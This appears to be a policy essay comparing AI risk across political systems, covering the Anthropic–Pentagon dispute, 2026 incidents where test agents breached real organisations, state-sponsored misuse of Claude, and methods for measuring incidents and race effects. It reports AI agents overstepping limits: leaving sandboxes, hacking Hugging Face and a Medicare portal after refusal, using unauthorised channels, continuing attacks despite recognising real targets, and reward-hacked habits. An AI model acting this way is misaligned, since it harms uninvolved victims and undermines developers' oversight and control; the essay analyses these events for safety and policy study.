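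Part of the disagreement was technical. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude once it was in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority still found enough risk because Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, send updates. By that standard, almost any company that supplies AI to the military could be a risk, since they all train their models and most update them.

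Defenders of the institutions view can point out that Anthropic openly refused its own country's military, sued, and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company would have no independent court to hear its case. But the refusal was expensive, and other suppliers will have noticed. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company made this argument itself, telling the court that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for turning down the Pentagon's demands. The refusal also may not have prevented any surveillance, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that accepts its terms.

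The department also has a democratic argument. Voters choose the president and Congress but not the head of an AI company, so it is odd to rely on a company to decide what the armed forces may do. An army also has good reason to worry about the hidden loyalties that Forethought describes, but Anthropic's restrictions were not hidden, since the company had asked for them in negotiations. The argument for leaving the decision to elected officials is stronger where the law already limits what they can do with AI, and Amodei complains that American law does not yet do so.

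On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the department can keep excluding Claude from its own systems and its contractors' military work, despite the company's victory in California.

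## AI incidents at developers and how they came to light

Flock's cameras and the Xinjiang police platform did roughly what their owners wanted, but in 2026 several American developers learned that their models had broken into the computers of organisations nobody had told them to attack. These were small, temporary losses of control, since the companies could still switch the models off. The incidents also show how developers handle their own mistakes, because most of the important dates are public.

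| Model and victim (2026) | Breach | Developer found it | Victim heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached) | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | Detected the attack itself | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |

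The dates in the third column come from the developers themselves.

### The victim that noticed

On 16 July, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure earlier that week. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the attacker was a group of its own agents.

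OpenAI had been testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and agents that were stuck on them left their isolated test environment and looked for answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July about activity in its own systems led staff to the agents, and the next day they linked the agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and begun to reconstruct it, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement.

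OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after an alert on 27 June, the staff on call decided the tests could continue. On 5 July the security team opened an incident because the agents had overloaded an internal service. The team rebuilt the service and the tests resumed, but the people in charge did not know about the message board. The agents were back online by 8 July.

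Sagan found the same problem in American nuclear forces, but OpenAI's staff could not cite military secrecy as an excuse. A free press could not have acted on these warnings because nobody outside the company knew about them. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by unintended methods, which may have taught them to look for such methods. That mistake has no obvious connection to American politics, and a developer in any country could make it.

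OpenAI published a detailed technical report on 26 August, in which it conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, as well as 19 July, when the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI disclosed those events itself, but outsiders must rely mostly on its account of what happened.

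### Three months without an alarm

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company started on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest breaches happened in April. Anthropic was able to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

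The error was an ordinary misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a partner that supplied the test environment, which left machines that should have been offline connected to the internet. Claude had been told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, so it mostly assumed that the real companies it found were part of the exercise. The three models involved behaved differently once they saw evidence that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the open internet but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped.

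Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. A developer has reason to prefer that explanation, because correcting a configuration is easier than changing how a model behaves. Opus 4.7's conduct does not fit that explanation very well. Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

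Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Occasional inspections by an American or Chinese regulator would therefore probably have missed them. Anthropic found them by searching all the runs for one particular sign, which it knew to look for because OpenAI had published an account of its own accident two days earlier.

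### Ninety-seven days in Australia

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also searched its old records and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June while researching medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, refused the agent some information, and the agent then got in without permission. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

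Australians learned about the breach 97 days after it happened, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows where the delay occurred. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach. The company waited at least another 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. The remaining 14 days were mainly the Australian government's responsibility. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

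*Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report reposted on HeadTopics, adds that Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI's security team already had a record of the incident, although Altman may not have known about it.

In New York, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach and complained about the company's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

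OpenAI informed Hugging Face within about a day of discovering that its agents were responsible for the attack, but took at least 29 days to inform Australia. Hugging Face had already announced the attack publicly, while Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had noticed nothing. This suggests that a developer moves faster when the victim can expose it. OpenAI may also have moved faster because the Hugging Face case was more serious, since the agents had run their own code on 41 of the company's servers. Anthropic told victims within three days even though they suspected nothing, so fear of exposure cannot be the only reason companies disclose incidents.

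The press and parliament revealed most of the embarrassing details. ABC News obtained OpenAI's email. On 23 November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, the government released almost 100 pages of messages, which showed that both the government and OpenAI had been slow. In some, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. An opposition politician or reporter in China could not have forced ministers to publish such correspondence.

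*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government released the recommendations of its review but kept the full report secret, apparently for national security reasons. For the same reason, the United States kept accidents at its military sites from the public for decades.

### Who forced the disclosures

Google's case became public through the press. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, mentions that Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April. It remains unclear when Google discovered the breach and how soon it told the companies. According to Axios, Meta has also said that at least one of its models hacked real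 systems during testing.

A victim forced the first disclosure, which led to OpenAI's admission. That admission prompted a competitor to search its records and publish what it found. OpenAI's wider review uncovered the Medicare breach, which the Australian government then announced. In Australia, these disclosures did not result from a legal duty to publish. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that companies there still decide whether to disclose.

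Defenders of the institutions view can fairly cite this sequence as evidence, because it depended on companies that could publish bad news about themselves and one another without official permission, and on reporters and legislators who could demand more information. But it also depended on luck. Of the four victims whose accounts we have, only Hugging Face detected the intrusion. If its security team had missed it too, OpenAI's alert on 19 July might still have uncovered the agents, but the other companies would have had no public warning on 16 or 21 July.

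The human-nature view explains the errors themselves better. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble and continued, as managers had at Bhopal and Fukushima. Anthropic and its partner each relied on an unchecked assumption. These are familiar mistakes, and American institutions did not prevent them.

### Incidents and rules in China

Incidents at Chinese developers have also become public. In January 2025 Wiz, a security company based in New York, found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database with more than a million log entries, including users' conversations. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz warned it, and Wiz published the story. Wiz, an outsider, forced the disclosure, much as Hugging Face did, but this was an ordinary security lapse in which no AI system had acted on its own.

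A case at Alibaba was closer to OpenAI's. In a technical paper about an AI agent called ROME, published at the end of 2025, researchers associated with the company reported that during training the agent had used some of its processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, although no task called for either. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged the activity. The researchers seem to have published this voluntarily, which counts against the idea that Chinese developers never admit such things. However, the account was a short passage in a long paper, and most reporters did not notice it for months.

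China requires more incident reporting to the government than Australia or the US federal government does. Since November 2025, it has required most network operators to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. A Chinese company that discovered an agent's break-in on its own network could not lawfully have waited 29 days to report it. The rules were written mainly for organisations that suffer an incident, so they are less suited to a developer whose model attacks someone else. Reports go to officials, who decide whether to tell anyone else.

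China's registration of AI services is largely about political content, but other official documents cover a broader range of risks. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance from September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. Early in 2026, the industry ministry warned users that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, could leave them open to attack if they configured it badly. An Austrian programmer created OpenClaw, so the warning did not embarrass a Chinese developer.

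Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, has done much to make Chinese work on these risks visible to foreigners. It publishes reports on China's safety research and policy, and it tests Chinese and American models for dangerous abilities. These tests cannot uncover an accident that happened during a company's private training run. Only the company, a victim or the government could report one.

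### What silence can mean

The American cases show that a lack of reported breaches does not mean that none have happened. All four cases in the table at the start of this section had happened by 15 July 2026, but the public did not yet know about any of them. Anyone who compared countries that day by counting reported breaches would have concluded that American developers had had none. Anthropic's managers would have sincerely agreed, because they did not know about any at their own company.

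A Chinese developer that has reported no breach of this kind may have had none, may have had one and not disclosed it publicly, or may have had one without noticing. The first explanation is plausible because DeepSeek's best model lagged behind the leading American ones in CAISI's evaluation, and a less capable model is less likely to get out of a test environment and into someone else's network. The second is also plausible because a Chinese company may inform the authorities privately and have good reasons not to inform the public.

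A developer's silence is stronger evidence that it had no breach if it would have been likely to disclose one. If a developer had a 50% chance of a breach during the year and a 90% chance of publishing any breach, its silence lowers the chance that it had one to about 9%. If it had only a 20% chance of publishing, its silence lowers the chance of a breach only to about 44%. Nobody knows either probability for Chinese or American developers, but the chance of publishing is probably lower where the government controls the press.

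Reports from foreign victims could reduce this uncertainty. If a Chinese model broke into a company in Germany, the company could announce it without Beijing's permission. But many such breaches would probably go unreported, since Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had all failed to notice an intruder.

### An American model and Chinese spies

The most important misuse case of 2025 involved both the United States and China. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people making only a few important decisions. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the group.

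Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It closed accounts and notified victims over the next ten days, and told the public about two months after detecting the campaign. No victim, reporter or legislator is known to have forced this disclosure. Reporting misuse by a hostile government is less risky for a company than reporting its own mistake, and the story supported Anthropic's argument that China's government is dangerous. Security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for them to check the attribution, and China denies sponsoring such attacks.

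If the attribution is correct, an authoritarian government chose the targets and a company in a democracy supplied the tool. This is a problem for the view that the world is safe as long as democracies have the best AI. The limits on chip sales that Amodei supports do not keep powerful AI from the Chinese Communist Party if its agents can use an American model over the internet. But the model ran on Anthropic's own computers, so the company could see what the group was doing and cut it off. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer in any country could have done so.

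States of all kinds spy on foreigners, including the United States, so the rivalry view explains this spying better than the institutions view does. Political systems may still affect which targets a government chooses and what it does with the information. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency has named China, Russia and North Korea as the countries behind hackers who targeted Australia and its allies. The agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, an increase of 80%, but that total does not separate out attacks that used AI. Australia is also unlikely to publish a list of American operations, because it belongs to an intelligence alliance with the United States.

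### Pauses, promises and inquiries

The developers responded quickly once they understood what had happened. OpenAI took the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack out of use and delayed some of its largest training runs. Axios reported in August that the company had also postponed the release of its next model, Astra. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, also mentions a temporary halt in training, though an AI system wrote that summary. OpenAI said that its new controls were slowing its research.

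But the companies chose these pauses and could decide when to end them. They can also change their longer-term promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set conditions for doing so, including that it would publicly disclose the change. The rivalry view predicts this kind of clause, which lets the least careful developer influence the standards of the others.

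The American government has relied mostly on voluntary agreements. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate their most powerful models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements under President Biden. Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website and called the disappearance one of several mixed signals from the administration.

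Evaluation before release would have come too late to prevent these breaches. The models that broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's three victims were all being tested inside their companies at the time, and OpenAI never meant to release the one that did most of the damage. China's registration system has the same gap, since it applies to services offered to the public. Both countries concentrate their checks on the point when a model reaches customers.

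Some American officials can act without the president's agreement. In August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. A Chinese province could hardly investigate a company that the national leadership wanted to protect. The American inquiries may still achieve little, because officials will have to find a law that covers what the agents did.

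Australia ran into that difficulty after the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the agent broke no existing law. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review and announced plans for a regulator that could test models and impose large penalties. It will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its AI from causing harm.

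Australia does not yet require AI incident reports by law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on incident reports, which asks the government only to "consider" requiring them within a fixed time. Ministers have gone further in public and plan to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

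Penalties could make developers less willing to report breaches. Suppose a company must pay $10 million for a breach it reports and $30 million for one it conceals and the government later discovers. If only one victim in four notices a breach, as in the cases above, and nobody else would reveal it, concealment costs the company $7.5 million on average, which is less than the fine for reporting. Reducing that fine to $5 million would make reporting cheaper. Australia seems to have recognised this problem, since companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Whistleblowers would also help by making concealed breaches more likely to come out.

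China imposed a four-hour reporting deadline without long public argument, while Australia will need well over a year after the Medicare breach to pass a law, if it passes one. In that time, a parliament can improve a proposal or let companies weaken it. Either country's regulator might keep the reports to itself. Other developers would benefit only if the regulator told them what went wrong soon enough for them to search their own records, as Anthropic did within two days of OpenAI's announcement.

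## How the competing claims could be tested

Counting known breaches is a poor way to determine where AI's dangers come from, because the breaches at American developers in 2026 became public partly by luck. A better test starts with a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human nature | Where AI capability and income are equal, people attempt misuse and make errors at similar rates under every political system | Attempts or errors are clearly more common under one type of government |
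| Institutions | Political systems differ in how many dangerous acts they prevent, how many harms they disclose or how many they repair | Equally rich and capable countries do equally well at all three |
| Rivalry | Developers put less effort into safety as a race tightens, under any government | Safety effort holds steady as competitors catch up, or falls under only one type of government |

The human-nature and institutions predictions can both be true because they concern different stages of a harm. Researchers therefore need separate figures for attempts, attempts that safeguards stopped, and repaired harms, as well as a total.

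Anyone who claims that the danger comes *mainly* from human nature must also predict that safeguards differ little between political systems, and should say in advance how little. Otherwise a study too small to detect a difference could seem to confirm the claim. Suppose one country had 10 errors and another of the same size had 20. Even if the true rates were equal, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. A cautious statistician would therefore report no significant difference, although one rate might be double the other. With 100 errors and 200, a split that uneven would almost never occur by chance.

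The institutions prediction has the opposite weakness of being too easy to satisfy. If a researcher compares prevention, disclosure and repair, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference that does not exist, there is a 14% chance of at least one false result. Its defenders should say in advance which of the three they expect to differ, and in which direction. For example, someone who accepts Shih's account of the Chinese Communist Party could predict that China stops dangerous AI projects sooner than the United States but tells the public less about them.

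### Measuring the effect of a race

A good test of the rivalry prediction would measure both each developer's safety effort and the pace of the whole industry. *Racing to the Precipice* concerned developers who cut precautions, but a race can also add danger through speed alone. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while its safety effort stays fixed. When more companies join, each may spend a smaller share on this research, yet the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates. Someone who watched only one company might see it slow down and wrongly conclude that competition was harmless.

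In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) measured how racing affects quality in another field. They studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which scores each structure's quality. Hill and Stein used facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as how many papers already existed about a protein, to estimate how much attention its structure would attract. They then compared structures near the top of this scale with structures near the bottom. Teams were 60% more likely to race each other to solve the structures near the top. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

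Promising proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked separately at government-funded groups whose task is to deposit a wide variety of structures and who care less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less as a protein's promise rose, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the drop. They also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition scientists expected. Scientists who expected more competition chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

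Scientists around the world contribute to the protein database, so researchers could check whether competition lowers quality as much in Chinese laboratories as in American or German ones. This would be an easy way to test the claim that races have the same effect under any government. But protein scientists in different countries compete for space in the same journals, and may behave more alike than their governments do. Their mistakes are also easier to repair than an AI catastrophe. Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at a cost of billions of dollars.

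*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) came closer to the subject by pairing participants and having them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. As the title indicates, being behind led people to take risks. Researchers could repeat the experiment in several countries, though participants in a game do not risk losing a company or an army.

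To study real developers, researchers would need to know how many days and staff each company devoted to safety tests before and after a competitor released a better model. Companies rarely publish these figures, but their written promises are easier to track. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers, some citing what competitors might do. This fits the rivalry prediction, but all four companies are American-owned, and a company can weaken a promise without doing less safety work.

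### When the record reverses the truth

If an authoritarian state has 20 AI incidents in a year and discloses 10% of them, while a democracy of the same size has 10 and discloses 50%, the public record will contain 2 incidents from the authoritarian state and 5 from the democracy. The democracy will look two and a half times as dangerous, although it is really half as dangerous. The order is reversed because the democracy's disclosure rate is five times as high, while the authoritarian state has only twice as many incidents.

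A researcher who knew both disclosure rates could calculate the true number of incidents by dividing the authoritarian state's 2 disclosed incidents by 0.1, which gives 20, and the democracy's 5 by 0.5, which gives 10. But if the researcher wrongly believed that the authoritarian state disclosed 40% of its incidents, the estimate for that state would be 5, and it would seem twice as safe as the democracy.

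Something similar happened during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* describes a series of early papers that found more deaths in democracies than in authoritarian states. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared official Covid deaths with excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. Among 93 countries with fairly reliable records, the more democratic ones reported more Covid deaths but had fewer excess deaths, after adjustment for age, income and other factors. The most autocratic governments left out about 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people each month than the most democratic ones did.

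The finding about undercounting is stronger than the finding that autocracies had more deaths, which was only marginally significant. Neumayer and Plümper also adjusted for the number of reported infections, so their comparison doesn't count a government's success in keeping the virus from spreading. A government that hides deaths may also hide infections. A gap between reported deaths and excess deaths does not prove deceit, because excess deaths include people who died of other causes when hospitals were full. A government can also prevent the comparison by withholding its total number of deaths, as Turkey did.

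There is no measure of harm from AI equivalent to excess deaths. Most researchers rely on databases of news reports, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that three of these databases draw mainly on English-language sources. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that a single volunteer often submits many of the reports about an incident. One volunteer said they stopped when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

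*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a raw count of incidents mixes how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. It recommends starting with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For face recognition, the question could be how many of the people police scan in a year are wrongly detained. If one city scans a million people and wrongly detains 10, while another scans 10,000 and wrongly detains 2, the first city's system is safer even though its total is higher.

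Counts of AI harms can be unstable even when the question is precise. Mengesha and colleagues used one database to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted 2 in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 figure was based on only 12 database entries, six of which concerned individual people. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from entries that covered many conversations at once, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. If a company in another country made no such statement, its chatbots would look thousands of times safer even if they were equally harmful.

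Epidemiologists can estimate the number of unrecorded cases by comparing two independent lists. Suppose reporters know of 40 wrongful arrests, lawyers know of 30, and 12 arrests are on both lists. The reporters have found 12 of the lawyers' 30 cases, or 40%. If they found the same share of all cases, there were about 100 in total. But if the police frighten reporters and lawyers away from the same cases, those cases will be missing from both lists and the estimate will be too low.

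### Comparisons that researchers could make

Researchers could follow one country through a period of democratic decline, during which its language, culture and wealth would stay roughly constant. The United States is a candidate, given its recent fall on V-Dem's index. Researchers would need yearly figures on how government agencies used AI, how many mistakes they made and how long victims waited for a remedy. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals as long as reporting bias stays the same. That bias would probably change, because governments that weaken democracy often put pressure on the press. If incidents doubled from 10 to 20 while the disclosure rate fell from 50% to 20%, recorded incidents would drop from 5 to 4. AI is also spreading quickly everywhere, so researchers would need a comparison country that adopted it at the same speed without a decline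 in democracy.

Researchers could also compare police forces that bought the same product under different governments. Chinese companies have sold surveillance AI to both mature democracies and autocracies, so suitable pairs probably exist. With the technology held constant, differences in harm would come from how the police used it. Researchers would need the system's logs, the lists of wanted people, the records of what happened after each match, and each force's setting for how similar two faces must be to trigger an alert. If one force's setting produced a false alert for every 100,000 people scanned and another's produced one for every 10,000, the second force would stop ten times as many innocent people with the same software. However, an authoritarian government is unlikely to hand over its logs, and the forces that agree to take part will probably be the ones with the least to hide.

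Comparing states or provinces within a country avoids many of the differences between countries. American states have different laws on licence-plate readers, so a researcher could compare how often officers misuse them under strict and lax rules. The data would come from search logs, which many police departments must already release on request. However, federal agencies obtain some of the licence-plate data informally, so a strict state's law may protect drivers less than it appears to. Because all American states hold competitive elections, the comparison would test a particular safeguard, such as a deadline for deleting data, rather than democracy as a whole. A police force could test a safeguard better by randomly choosing which districts must find independent evidence before they arrest anyone on a face match.

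To compare developers, experts could grade safety practices without knowing which country each company was in. The closest existing test is the Future of Life Institute's index, for which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a scale on which an A+ is worth 4.3 points. The five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, but the American scores ranged from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.65 for xAI, which scored below two of the Chinese companies. Mistral, from France, came last with 0.33. The institute concludes that "inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one".

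The experts knew which company they were grading, and the institute briefed them on Chinese regulation to keep them from judging Chinese companies by American habits. The index also rewards openness by giving companies credit for answering the institute's survey, which four of the five American companies did but only one of the Chinese companies did. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that does not disclose good ones.

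In a blind version, a separate team would translate all the evidence into one language and remove the names of companies, places and laws. Afterwards the graders could guess each company's country, and if they did no better than chance, the blinding had worked. This would remove prejudice, but the graders could still judge only what a company had disclosed. To get around that, inspectors would have to collect the same internal records from every company, and both governments would have to let them in.

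The most trustworthy outcomes are those that no government or company can hide. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official economic growth with the night-time light recorded by satellites. He estimated that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he explains that they exaggerate public investment and government spending, which outsiders cannot verify, but not figures that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade.

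Researchers could look for AI harms that cross borders. For example, they could put decoy servers on the internet and record every AI agent that tried to break in, wherever its developer was. This would count attempts directly, including those the developer never noticed. The main flaw is that an intruder's origin is hard to establish, because an agent can act through rented computers in a third country, and a Chinese group can use an American model. Anyone can also test open-weight models without the developer's permission. Neither approach would reveal a wrongful arrest inside Russia or an accident on a company's private network.

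### Two countries and a single catastrophe

Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a difference in safety between the two countries' developers could come from chips, money, language or business culture instead of politics. Studying more companies in each country would not solve this problem, because the comparison would still cover only two political systems.

The effect of a company's position in the race is especially hard to separate from the effect of its government. If people take more risks when they are behind, as the experiment with pairs of participants suggests, Chinese developers might be careless because they are trying to catch up, in which case they would become more careful if they took the lead. Mistral offers a comparison because it is behind the leading American companies but works in a democracy with strict AI laws. Its last place in the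 index fits the idea that position or money matters more than politics, but it is only one company, and it did not answer the survey. The United Arab Emirates, a rich authoritarian state that trains its own models and buys American chips, could help to separate the effect of politics from the effects of wealth and access to chips. No authoritarian state currently leads the race, so nobody can observe how developers in such a state would behave in the lead.

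Researchers cannot wait for enough catastrophes to compare their rates across political systems. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Distinguishing a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2% would take centuries, and the technology would change long before then. People looking back will also never find a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

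Researchers can count near misses instead, as Sagan did for American nuclear forces. But nobody knows how many near misses there are for every catastrophe, and the ratio may differ between countries. If a country had 50 near misses a year and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, its yearly risk would be about 5%. Another country with only 20 near misses, each with a 1 in 200 chance, would have a risk of about 10%.

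Governments could also hold drills in which an official orders a company, without warning, to shut down a model and times how long it takes. This would test whether the company could act quickly, but not whether a president or party leader would give the order when the model was earning billions or helping to win a war.

### Disagreements that data cannot settle

Some of the dispute is about what counts as harm. When police in Xinjiang detain someone because a police data platform flagged a donation to a mosque, the Chinese government may think the system worked, while Human Rights Watch considers the detention a serious abuse. Anyone who builds a database of harms must decide whether to include such detentions, and that decision can determine which country looks more dangerous. The indexes of democracy involve similar judgements, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* acknowledges.

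People also weigh harms differently. Some may accept a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe to avoid a permanent dictatorship, while others would accept the dictatorship to avoid the added risk. Some want rulers they can vote out, even if those rulers are no better at managing AI. Researchers might be able to estimate how much that preference would reduce safety, but they cannot determine whether the reduction is worth accepting. Nor can they decide how much weight a government should give to foreigners or future generations.

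Values also affect how much evidence a person wants before acting. Suppose experts agreed there was a 30% chance that a government would use advanced chips to do great harm. Someone who thought that supplying a dangerous government was nine times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one would refuse to sell at any chance above 10%, so they would refuse in this case. Someone who thought the two mistakes were equally bad would sell the chips, because they would refuse only if the chance were above 50%.
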